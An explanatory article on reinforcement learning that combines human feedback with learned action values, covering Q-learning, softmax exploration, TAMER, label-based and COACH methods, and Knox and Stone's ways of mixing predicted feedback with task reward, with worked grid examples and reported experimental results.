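# Combining human feedback with learned action values in reinforcement learning

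## What is an action value, and why add a person's feedback to it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In many of its methods, the agent estimates how much reward will follow each available action in the long run. This estimate is the action value, and an agent with accurate action values can act well simply by picking the action with the highest value. A person watching the agent can provide a different kind of information by marking an action as right or wrong, criticising a recorded run, suggesting the next move or taking over the controls. Since the 1990s, researchers have built methods that combine such feedback with the agent's action values, mostly to shorten the long trial and error that learning from reward alone requires.

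### States, rewards and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability Pr(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The reward is the task reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. It does not include a person's feedback on the agent's behaviour.

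A world of six squares is enough to show how the parts fit together.

| top-left | top-middle | top-right |
|---|---|---|
| **start** | **pit** | **goal** |

Each square is a state. The agent begins every run in the start square and can move up, down, left or right. A move against the outer wall leaves it where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of +10, entering the pit gives −10, and either one ends the run. All other moves give 0. The only safe way to the goal is up, right, right, down.

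Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so with γ = 0.9 the safe route is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 from the start square. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic". Only the next reward would count, and in the start square the agent would have no reason to prefer moving up to bumping into the wall.

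A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks actions, often a set of probabilities π(a|s). Two quantities measure how good things are under a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ Pr(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′

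V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a), summing over the actions a

The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Under the best possible policy, moving right from the top-middle square has an action value of 9, because the goal is then one step away. Moving up wastes a step against the wall and is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Moving left is worth 7.29, and moving down is worth −10. The state value is 9, so the advantages of these four moves are 0, −0.9, −1.71 and −19. No action can have a positive advantage under the best policy, but a good move can have a large positive advantage under a poor one.

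### The Q-learning update

The agent does not know the transition and reward functions, so it has to learn the values from experience. In Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, it keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a) ], with the maximum over the actions b available in s′

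The term r + γ max Q(s′,b) is a new estimate of the action's value. It combines the reward just received with the highest value in the table for the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, every value in the table starts at 0, and the agent happens to take the safe route in its first run. The first three moves change nothing, because they bring no reward and lead to squares whose values are all 0. The last move, down from the top-right square, brings a reward of 10, so its value becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5. In the second run, the move right from the top-middle square leads to a square whose best value is now 5, so the move's value rises to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.25. If the agent repeats the route, the table changes as follows.

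| Successful runs | start, up | top-left, right | top-middle, right | top-right, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Correct value | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the learned action values converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each pair must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite sum, as they do with a rate of 1/k at the k-th try. A constant rate of 0.5 breaks that last condition, but it does no harm in a grid where nothing happens by chance. Watkins and Dayan note that no method could guarantee the best policy without trying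 every action in every state infinitely often.

### Exploration

That demand rules out an agent that always takes the action with the highest current value. With a table of zeros and ties settled in favour of "left", such an agent would bump into the wall beside the start square for ever, since the move brings 0 and its value stays at 0. The agent needs some randomness. One common remedy, ε-greedy selection, is to take a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued one otherwise. Another is the Boltzmann or softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ):

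π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ), summing over all actions b

The number τ is the temperature. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write the rule without it, which amounts to τ = 1. For an agent in the top-middle square that already knows the correct values, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Action | Value | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 10 |
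|---|---|---|---|
| right | 9 | 63% | 34% |
| up | 8.1 | 26% | 31% |
| left | 7.29 | 11% | 29% |
| down (pit) | −10 | almost 0 | 5% |

At τ = 10 the agent walks into the pit about one time in twenty, even though its action values rate that move as worse. At τ = 1 it almost never does, but it still wastes a step more than a third of the time. The action probabilities depend only on the differences between values. For example, "right" and "up" differ by 0.9, so the odds of "right" against "up" are exp(0.9/τ), however high or low the two values are. The temperature is therefore in the same units as the reward, and multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten.

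An exploring agent does not always take the action it believes is best. An on-policy method estimates the values of the policy the agent is following, including this exploration. An off-policy method estimates the values of one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a different one, whereas the on-policy method Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next. Suppose an agent with correct values moves right from the top-left square and then, while exploring, steps down into the pit. The Q-learning target for the first move is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the Sarsa target is 0.9 × (−10) = −9.

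Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a larger grid with a cliff along one side, where each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and the agent explores with ε = 0.1. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off when it explores. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. This difference matters when a person influences the agent's actions, because an off-policy method such as Q-learning can in principle learn about the best policy from actions someone else chose.

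### Why reward alone is slow

In the table of successful runs, the value of the first move was still 0 after three runs, because the reward changes the value of the last move first and its effect moves back only one square per run. Sutton and Barto show the same thing on a bigger grid with a single reward at the end of a long path. After one run, a one-step method has strengthened only the last action, while a method that passes credit back over ten steps has strengthened the last ten.

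Passing credit back faster does not help before the first success. An agent that moves at random in the six-square grid reaches the goal in one run out of eleven and ends in the pit in the other ten. With a fourth column and a second pit square, the chance of reaching the goal drops to one in 29, and with ten columns to one in 9,349. A Q-learner does somewhat better because it soon learns to avoid the moves that end in a pit, but falling into a pit doesn't teach it where the goal is. Practical tasks are far larger. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, mention that an agent may need millions of training samples to learn a good policy for a video game.

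### What a watching person can add

Someone who can see the whole grid knows that "up" is the right first move. If they label it as right just once, in the first run, the agent gets a hint that its own updates would not have produced until the fourth success. The teacher, whoever gives the feedback, is usually a person. In experiments it is often an oracle, a program that stands in for a person, and in recent work it is sometimes a language model. Zhang and colleagues stress that a teacher need not be able to perform the task, only to judge how well the agent performs it.

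Teachers can intervene in quite different ways, and the literature has no settled names for them. Najar and Chetouani point out that some authors use "feedback" for a verdict on an action and others for a correction of it, and that a few even count demonstrations as advice. The main forms look like this in the grid:

| Form | What the teacher does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Judges the action just taken | "Wrong" after a move down from the top-middle square |
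| Critique of a recorded run | Goes through a finished run and judges individual steps | Marks the step that led into the pit |
| Correction | Names the action the agent should have taken | "Right, not down" |
| Action advice | Names an action before the agent moves | "Up" in the start square |
| Intervention | Blocks an action or acts in the agent's place | Stops the move into the pit and steers right |
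| Comparison | Picks the better of two stretches of behaviour | Prefers the run that went up first |

Advice conveys more than a label does. With four actions to choose from, a reliable "wrong" still leaves three, whereas reliable advice identifies the right one. Labels require less from the teacher and can take almost any form. Najar and Chetouani list numbers between −1 and 1, plain right or wrong, and words of praise. Teachers have delivered labels through buttons, speech, gestures and even recordings of brain activity.

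The idea goes back at least to 1959, when John McCarthy described the "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) presented an early design for Q-learning, meant to reduce the large number of training runs. An observer watches the agent and occasionally writes instructions in a simple programming language. The method inserts these instructions into the neural network that computes the agent's values, and further reinforcement learning refines them. In 2001, Isbell and colleagues described Cobot, a software agent in an online text community that learned from users' approval and disapproval. In TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), the agent learns a model of the teacher's feedback. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping, which treats labels as evidence about which action is best, and an algorithm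 for it called Advise.

All these designs face the difficulty that an action value is an amount of reward and a label is not. Suppose the agent in the grid has made two successful runs, so that moving right from the top-middle square has a value of 2.25 and the other three moves have 0. The teacher then marks the move right as wrong, by mistake. If the designer counts "wrong" as −1 and adds it to the value, the move drops to 1.25 and remains the agent's first choice. If the rewards were +0.1 and −0.1 instead of +10 and −10, the best route would be the same, but the move's value would be 0.0225, and the same label would lower it to −0.9775, below the other three moves.

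Action values and human feedback can also both be wrong, in different ways. Early action values are mostly zeros because the agent lacks experience, and under Watkins and Dayan's conditions more experience corrects them. A teacher may press the wrong button or react so late that the label is applied to the next action, but such errors tend to average out over many labels. If the teacher misunderstands the task, however, the same mistake will recur in every run, and more labels will not correct it. Any rule for combining the two sources therefore needs to set how much a label counts relative to reward, and to adjust that weight as the agent's own estimates improve.

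## What does a person's "good" or "bad" say about an action?

When a teacher presses "good" after a move, the agent receives a number, usually +1. That number could be a reward to accumulate, a judgment that already accounts for later consequences, a label marking the move as correct, or a sign that the move was better than what the agent normally does. Each interpretation leads to a different learning rule, and feedback that works well under one rule can ruin training under another.

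In the table, f is the feedback after action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and π* is the policy the teacher wants the agent to learn.

| Reading | Formula | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Q(s,a) = f + γ max Q(s′,b) | Seeks the highest long-run total of feedback |
| Complete judgement | H(s,a) ≈ f | Takes the action with the highest predicted feedback |
| Label | f > 0 if a = π*(s), otherwise f < 0 | Infers which action is best |
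| Advantage | f ≈ Q(s,a) − V(s) under the agent's present policy | Makes the action more or less likely |

### Feedback as reward

If feedback is a reward, every existing reinforcement learning algorithm can use it unchanged. The teacher also does not have to judge every move, because Q-learning can pass credit for a single reward at the goal back to earlier moves. Cobot, the agent in the online text community, used its users' approval as reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a similar design by Thomaz and Breazeal from 2006, in which a Q-learning agent in a virtual kitchen received the sum of the teacher's feedback and the task reward at each step. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) lists Cobot and a controller for a prosthetic arm among the successes of this approach.

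The trouble starts when the teacher praises progress towards the goal. In the six-square grid, an agent in the top-middle square needs two more moves, right and then down. Suppose the teacher gives +1 for each of them and −0.5 if the agent steps back from the top-right square to the top-middle one. The discount is 0.9, and for the moment there is no task reward. The agent can finish, or it can go back and forth for ever:

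finishing: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

going back and forth: 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 1 − 0.9³ × 0.5 + … = (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9

A Q-learner that explores enough will discover the larger total and then avoid the goal. In the top-right square, moving down is worth 1, while moving left is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.89 ≈ 2.1. The agent learns the wrong policy even though the teacher praised every correct move and scolded the wrong one. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

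The teacher could break this loop by making the penalty for stepping back larger than 0.71, or by giving more than 2.1 for the last move. Both thresholds depend on the discount, which a teacher will rarely know. At a discount of 0.8, the agent finishes without any change to the feedback. At 0.99, the loop is worth 25.4, and the last move would need a reward above 24.6. Adding the task reward can also help. At the original discount, a reward of +10 for entering the goal makes finishing worth 10.9, which is more than the loop, but with a goal reward of only +1 the agent would still prefer to go back and forth. Potential-based shaping, a way of choosing added rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged, prevents such loops, but a teacher pressing buttons is unlikely to produce rewards of this form by chance.

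### Do people create such loops?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested this on 39 people recruited online. The participants saw a three-by-three grid with a path, a garden and a house, and had to teach 24 dogs to walk along the path to the house without entering the garden. Each dog made one move, and together the moves covered every tile and every direction. After each move, the participant set a slider between a mild shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

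On one round trip through this grid, a dog follows the path almost to the house, then returns to its starting tile through the garden. The average feedback for the six moves adds up to +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. Only one participant gave feedback in the pattern that a reward-maximising learner would need.

Such loops would do no harm if the participants believed that dogs ignore later rewards. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) checked this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a fuller analysis of the same experiment. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. People might also regard praise as talk but treats and shocks as real incentives. In a further experiment with 80 people, half used a purely physical feedback scale (shock, tap, rub,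 biscuit) and half a purely verbal one. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group contained a loop.

The loops shrink when people train one learner over time. In the 2015 paper, 37 people taught a single dog for eight simulated days while it improved according to a fixed script. On the last day, the total reward for the dog's round trip through the garden averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 people. Rewards for correct moves also declined over the days but stayed above zero even when the dog no longer made mistakes.

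These results are strong evidence against the reward reading, at least for small grids and untrained teachers. It is less clear what should replace it. When Ho and colleagues (2019) grouped the 39 participants by their feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the label reading predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Misunderstanding does not explain this, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand. These participants may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the direction, or may have assumed that it could tell path from garden. An agent that treated their feedback as a judgment of whether each move was correct would learn to stay on the path but not which way to walk.

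### TAMER: predicting the teacher's verdict

If people's feedback judges actions rather than rewarding them, the agent should not add it up over time. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) assumes that the teacher considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. The agent therefore chooses the action it expects to bring the best immediate feedback, which is equivalent to using a discount of 0. In the top-right square, it predicts +1 for moving down and −0.5 for moving left, so it moves down and reaches the goal.

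The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The agent ignores the task reward and learns a feedback model, H(s,a), by regression, the standard technique for fitting a function to numerical examples. In the linear version, a list of numbers x describes the state and the action, and each number has a weight in the list w. At every step the agent does the following:

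1. It predicts the feedback for each available action as H(s,a) = w·x, the weighted sum of the numbers.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the teacher responds with feedback f, it computes the error, f − H(s,a).
4. It corrects the weights: w ← w + α × error × x.
5. If the teacher does not respond, it leaves the weights alone, because the teacher may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

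The agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, so the predictions have to put the actions in the same order as the teacher would, but they don't have to match the teacher's numbers. Always taking the top action also makes the agent explore, because an action that keeps getting negative feedback eventually drops below another. Suppose the predictions for two actions are 0.5 and 0.3, the teacher responds to the higher-rated one with −1, and the step size α is 0.5. Its prediction falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.5) = −0.25, and the agent tries the other action next time. Knox and Stone note that this way of exploring fails if the teacher does not know of a good action or cannot tell how good it is.

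### Feedback that arrives late

A person needs time to react, and a fast agent may have taken other steps by then. Knox and Stone (2009) therefore divide the credit for each press among the recent steps. They assume that the press refers to one step and describe the teacher's delay by a probability distribution. A step's credit is the probability that the teacher was reacting to a moment within that step, and the credits add up to 1. The distribution always gives zero probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, since nobody reacts that fast.

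In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the teacher presses the key just as a step ends, the credit divides as follows:

| Time before the press | 0–0.15 s | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.45–0.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
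| Credit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies each step's description x by its credit, adds the results and uses the sum to make one correction. Suppose each of these steps has its own weight, all weights are 0, the feedback is +1 and α is 0.2. The weights then rise by 0, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. Some moves get credit they did not deserve, but a move that repeatedly comes shortly before praise will get more credit than the moves around it. The method still depends on a teacher who can judge a move within about a second. If the effects of a move stay hidden for a minute, dividing credit over the last half second does not help.

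### How well TAMER learned

In Tetris the agent places fewer than one piece per second, so teachers can judge each placement. Nine people trained the agent. Five knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Each person did two practice runs and then a third, which Knox and Stone report. They compared the results of the third run with other researchers' published results for agents that learned from the game alone.

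| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned by far the fastest at the start, and its best average was somewhat higher than that of relational reinforcement learning. The other three methods eventually performed much better than TAMER, but they needed at least 1,500 games to reach their best. Most teachers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. Knox and Stone (2008) suspect that the fixed learning rate limited TAMER's performance, since some of the better agents used the same kind of function. The teachers also had practice runs, so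 their experience was not limited to the three games.

The Mountain Car comparison was fairer, because Knox and Stone ran the competing Sarsa agents themselves, using the same features. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time. On average, the TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned Sarsa agent for the first five episodes and about the same afterwards. The agents trained by the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than that Sarsa agent. Both experiments suggest using feedback early and task reward later, which Knox and Stone proposed as the next step.

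### Feedback as a label

TAMER still relies on the size of the feedback. If a teacher gives +1 for one good move and five quick presses for another, the model learns a difference between them that the teacher may not have intended. The label reading keeps only the verdict. The agent asks which target policy would best explain the feedback so far, and Ho and colleagues (2019) write this as

Pr(π* | history) ∝ Pr(π*) × Pr(f₁|s₁,a₁,π*) × Pr(f₂|s₂,a₂,π*) × …

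Pr(π*) is how plausible the policy was before any feedback. Each other factor is the probability that a teacher with that policy in mind would have responded as the actual teacher did. If teachers sometimes make mistakes, the factor for a "wrong" label on a correct move is small but not zero, so one mistaken label cannot rule out the best policy. The Bayesian treatment of labels, which includes Advise, develops this idea.

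The formula can also account for differences between teachers. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) treat feedback as discrete communication that depends on the behaviour the teacher wants and on the teacher's strategy. For example, if a teacher gives feedback only on mistakes, silence is evidence that the action was right.

Labels combine well with action values because they do not need to be in the same units as the task reward. However, they do not show how much better or worse an action is. In the top-middle square, a wasted step against the wall and a step into the pit are both labeled "wrong", although their advantages are −0.9 and −19. Information about the size of that difference has to come from the task reward.

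### COACH: better than usual

A label also assumes that the verdict on a move stays the same throughout training. Teachers may instead praise a mediocre move while the agent is poor and scold it once the agent can do better. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage describes this behaviour. Suppose an agent at a crossing can walk through a flowerbed, take a detour or follow the shortest path, with action values of −10, 5 and 9. If it almost always makes the same choice, the state value is close to the value of that choice, and the advantages are:

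| What the agent usually does | Flowerbed | Detour | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | 0 | +15 | +19 |
| Detour | −15 | 0 | +4 |
| Shortest path | −19 | −4 | 0 |

The detour's score falls from +15 to −4 as the agent improves, even though the detour itself doesn't change. Praise for the shortest path fades to zero once the agent takes it reliably. Larger improvements get stronger feedback. Animal trainers learn to give feedback in all three ways.

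MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to give feedback to a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants were first told that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Each dog showed its usual behaviour for two episodes, but in the third every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that third episode, which was identical for everyone.

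| Earlier behaviour | Change in the last episode | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Deterioration | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step if the dog had behaved badly before and scolded it otherwise. Feedback in the improving group differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ reliably from each other. A fixed judgment of the action cannot explain this change of sign, which is a problem for both TAMER and simple labels. The advantage does not fully explain the feedback either. The detour's advantage is about zero for a dog that always takes it, yet the people teaching that dog gave the most negative feedback. They seem to have compared the dog's behavior with the best route as well as with its past behavior. The paper does not state how many people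 took part.

Other findings also suggest that feedback reflects an action's advantage, but they are easier to explain in other ways. Cobot's developers, among others, saw users give less feedback as training went on, which could equally reflect a shrinking advantage or boredom. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, praise for correct moves also declined, but it stayed positive even on days when the dog made no mistakes and the advantage would have been zero.

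### How COACH learns

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", builds on a type of algorithm with two parts. The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, and the critic is a learned estimate of the state values. After each step the critic computes the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which shows how much better or worse the step turned out than expected. If the critic's values are correct, this error equals the advantage on average. The actor then makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. MacGlashan and colleagues reason that a teacher whose feedback already behaves like an advantage can take the critic's place. The update is

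Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which the parameters have to change to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the fact that the agent takes, and so receives feedback on, its favourite actions most often.

With a softmax policy and one parameter per action, praise of size f raises the parameter of the chosen action by αf(1 − π(s,a)) and lowers that of every other action b by αfπ(s,b). Without feedback, the parameters don't change. If the agent has four equally likely actions and α is 1, a single +1 raises the chosen action's probability from 25% to 48%, while a single −1 instead lowers it to 11%.

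This rule converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for each action equals Q(s,a) minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state. Feedback equal to either the advantage or the action value itself meets this condition. Both values depend on the agent's current policy, so the teacher has to judge from the agent's behaviour how good that policy is. People seem able to do this. In the eight-day experiment of Ho and colleagues (2015), participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its scripted skill level at 0.93 on average.

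To account for late feedback, COACH applies each button press to the step a fixed time earlier and to the steps before it, and the weight is multiplied by a factor λ for each step further back. MacGlashan and colleagues used a delay of about 0.2 seconds on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary feedback λ was 0.95, so the weight halved in just under half a second. For a stronger +4 button λ was 0.9999, which spread the praise almost evenly over the robot's actions in the last minute or two.

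One of the paper's authors used COACH to teach this robot five behaviours around a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER tended to forget earlier lessons, and a constructed example shows why. Suppose repeated praise has raised the predicted feedback for staying still to 4, while the prediction for moving forward is 3. The robot stays still, and the teacher gives it a single +1. With α = 0.5, the prediction for staying still falls to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, which is below 3, so the robot starts moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately gave feedback in the ways it was designed for, so the robot study shows what COACH can do with a skilled teacher but not how well it would work with an ordinary one.

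### What happens when the reading is wrong

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulated 8-by-5 grid, where a program acted as the teacher. The program gave feedback in three ways, and they ran each combination of method and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER, simplified | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only: +5 at the goal, −1 on bad squares | Learns well | Can fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
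| Verdict on each action: +1 for an optimal move, plus the goal and bad-square rewards | Fails because of loops | Learns well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learns well |
| Advantage over the present policy | Mostly flounders; 14% of runs still poor after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improve | Learns best |

Each method did best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH handled the other kinds of feedback better than the other methods did. However, the 29% failure rate is weak evidence against TAMER because the test used a simplified version. That version added αf to a running total after each response, whereas the original corrects a prediction, which stops rising once it matches the feedback. The simulated advantages were also exact, unlike the feedback from the dog trainers, who scolded a steady detour that should have earned about zero.

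## At which points in Q-learning can feedback enter?

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, set out to combine TAMER's fast start with the better long-run results of learning from task reward. In TAMER+RL, a person first trains a TAMER agent and then stops giving feedback. The feedback model H(s,a) is then fixed, and an agent that learns from task reward uses the model's predictions as guidance.

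The predictions can enter at any stage of the learning loop, and Knox and Stone tried eight ways of adding them:

| Where feedback enters | Method | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βH(s,a) |
| Reward | Potential-based shaping | R′ = R + c[φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁)], where φ(s) is the highest H(s,a) in state s |
| Starting values | Initialisation | Q(s,a) ≈ cH(s,a) before learning starts |
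| Features | Extra feature | H(s,a) joins the numbers that describe s and a |
| Value estimate | Value augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + cH(s,a) wherever the agent uses Q |
| Action set | Extra action | One more action: "do whatever H rates highest" |
| Choice of action | Action biasing | The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βH(s,a) but updates Q as usual |
| Choice of action | Control sharing | With probability p the agent takes the action with the highest H(s,a); otherwise it chooses as usual |

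The weight β and the probability p shrink as learning goes on, while c stays constant.

Reward shaping treats predicted feedback as part of the task reward, so the update passes it back to earlier states. Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent did the same with the teacher's actual feedback. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for reaching a state where the model predicts high feedback for at least one action. An extra feature lets the agent learn how much to rely on the predicted feedback. The extra action has its own value, which the designer initially sets to the same number in every state.

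Value augmentation uses the sum Q + cH both to choose actions and to compute the update. When Q is stored in a table, this is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with the table initialized to the initial Q plus cH, because H never changes and each correction to Q changes the sum by the same amount. The influence of the feedback therefore fades with experience, even though c stays constant.

### One state, three actions

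Suppose an agent at a junction can go left, straight or right, and the weight β is 2.

| Action | Q | H | Q + 2H |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 5 | −0.8 | 3.4 |
| straight | 4 | +0.5 | 5 |
| right | 1 | +1 | 3 |

Leaving random exploration aside, the three main methods lead to three different choices:

- **Reward shaping:** the agent goes left, because the feedback has not yet changed its action values.
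- **Action biasing:** the agent goes straight, which has the highest sum.
- **Control sharing:** the agent goes right with probability p and left otherwise. It never goes straight, although that action does fairly well on both counts.

The methods also differ in what the agent learns afterwards. Suppose the agent already has the correct value of 5 for going left, and the learning rate is 0.5. Under reward shaping, each move left brings an extra reward of 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6, so the update pulls the value towards 3.4. The value falls to 4.2 after one visit and 3.8 after two, and on the third visit the agent goes straight. Its estimate of the task reward for going left is now too low, and the error will spread to the values of states that lead to the junction.

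Under action biasing, the entry for "left" stays at 5. If β shrinks by 2% after every episode and the other values do not change, the agent goes back to moving left after 48 episodes. The teacher's mistaken dislike of "left" lowers the agent's reward for a while but does not change the values in the table.

### Eight methods on Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested the methods on Mountain Car, where the agent receives −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of the hill. They used Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes each correction back over several steps, so the results do not come from Q-learning itself. They expected other methods that learn action values to behave similarly.

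The feedback models came from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task. One model performed near the middle of the 19, and the other was the best. Knox and Stone ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 episodes per run. For methods with a weight to set, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the best. The weights for reward shaping and action biasing shrank by 2% after each episode. The probability in control sharing started at 1 and shrank at the same rate.

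The starting values affected the results a great deal. Sarsa(λ) alone did better over 500 episodes when all values started at 0, but almost every combination did better when they started at about −120. Suppose the feedback model recommends an action that leads to the goal in 90 steps, so its value should be about −90. If the value starts at 0, learning lowers it, and untried actions look better because their values are still 0. The agent would have to try all the bad actions to find out that they are worse. If the value starts at −120, learning raises it, so the agent's own experience supports the guidance.

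The table shows how the methods did from the low starting values, compared with the stronger version of Sarsa(λ) alone.

| Method | Total reward over 500 episodes | Reward in the last 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Best with both models | Roughly tied for best |
| Control sharing | Second best | About equal to action biasing |
| Reward shaping | Better | Better |
| Value augmentation | Better | Better |
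| Initialisation | No consistent gain | Better |
| Potential-based shaping | Small gain with the best model | Better, but barely so with one model |
| Extra action | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one | No gain |
| Extra feature | Worse | No gain |

With the best feedback model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the 500 episodes than a TAMER agent that simply followed the model.

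The guidance improved performance as well as saving time. Knox and Stone ran Sarsa(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, and over the last 100 it averaged −102.8 per episode from the high starting values and −98.8 from the low ones. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes still did better, with half as much training.

The failures have several possible causes. When H is added as an extra feature, it has a single weight per action, so one update changes the agent's estimates across the whole state space. Methods like Sarsa(λ) often learn poorly from such features. Potential-based shaping requires information about which states are better, but the feedback seems to have carried information mainly about which action is better within a state. The teachers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states. Knox and Stone had tuned Sarsa(λ) for its original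 features and starting values, which put any method that changed either at a disadvantage.

### A second task and a range of weights

In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Knox and Stone (2011) retested the four most successful methods. They repeated the Mountain Car experiment with at least 40 runs and added Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and receives +1 for every step the pole stays upright. One author trained the feedback model for Cart Pole. They counted a method as fully successful if it beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the TAMER agent alone, in both total reward and end-of-run performance.

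| Method | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Full success | Full success |
| Control sharing | Full success | Full success |
| Value augmentation | Failed only to beat TAMER's total reward | Full success, but significantly worse than the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | Failed only to beat TAMER's total reward | No significant difference from Sarsa(λ) alone |

These results use the best weight for each method. Knox and Stone also varied the weights and compared the methods on their performance at the worst weight, the range of weights that helped, and whether the same weights worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, with neither clearly better than the other, followed by value augmentation and then reward shaping.

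### Feedback and task reward at the same time

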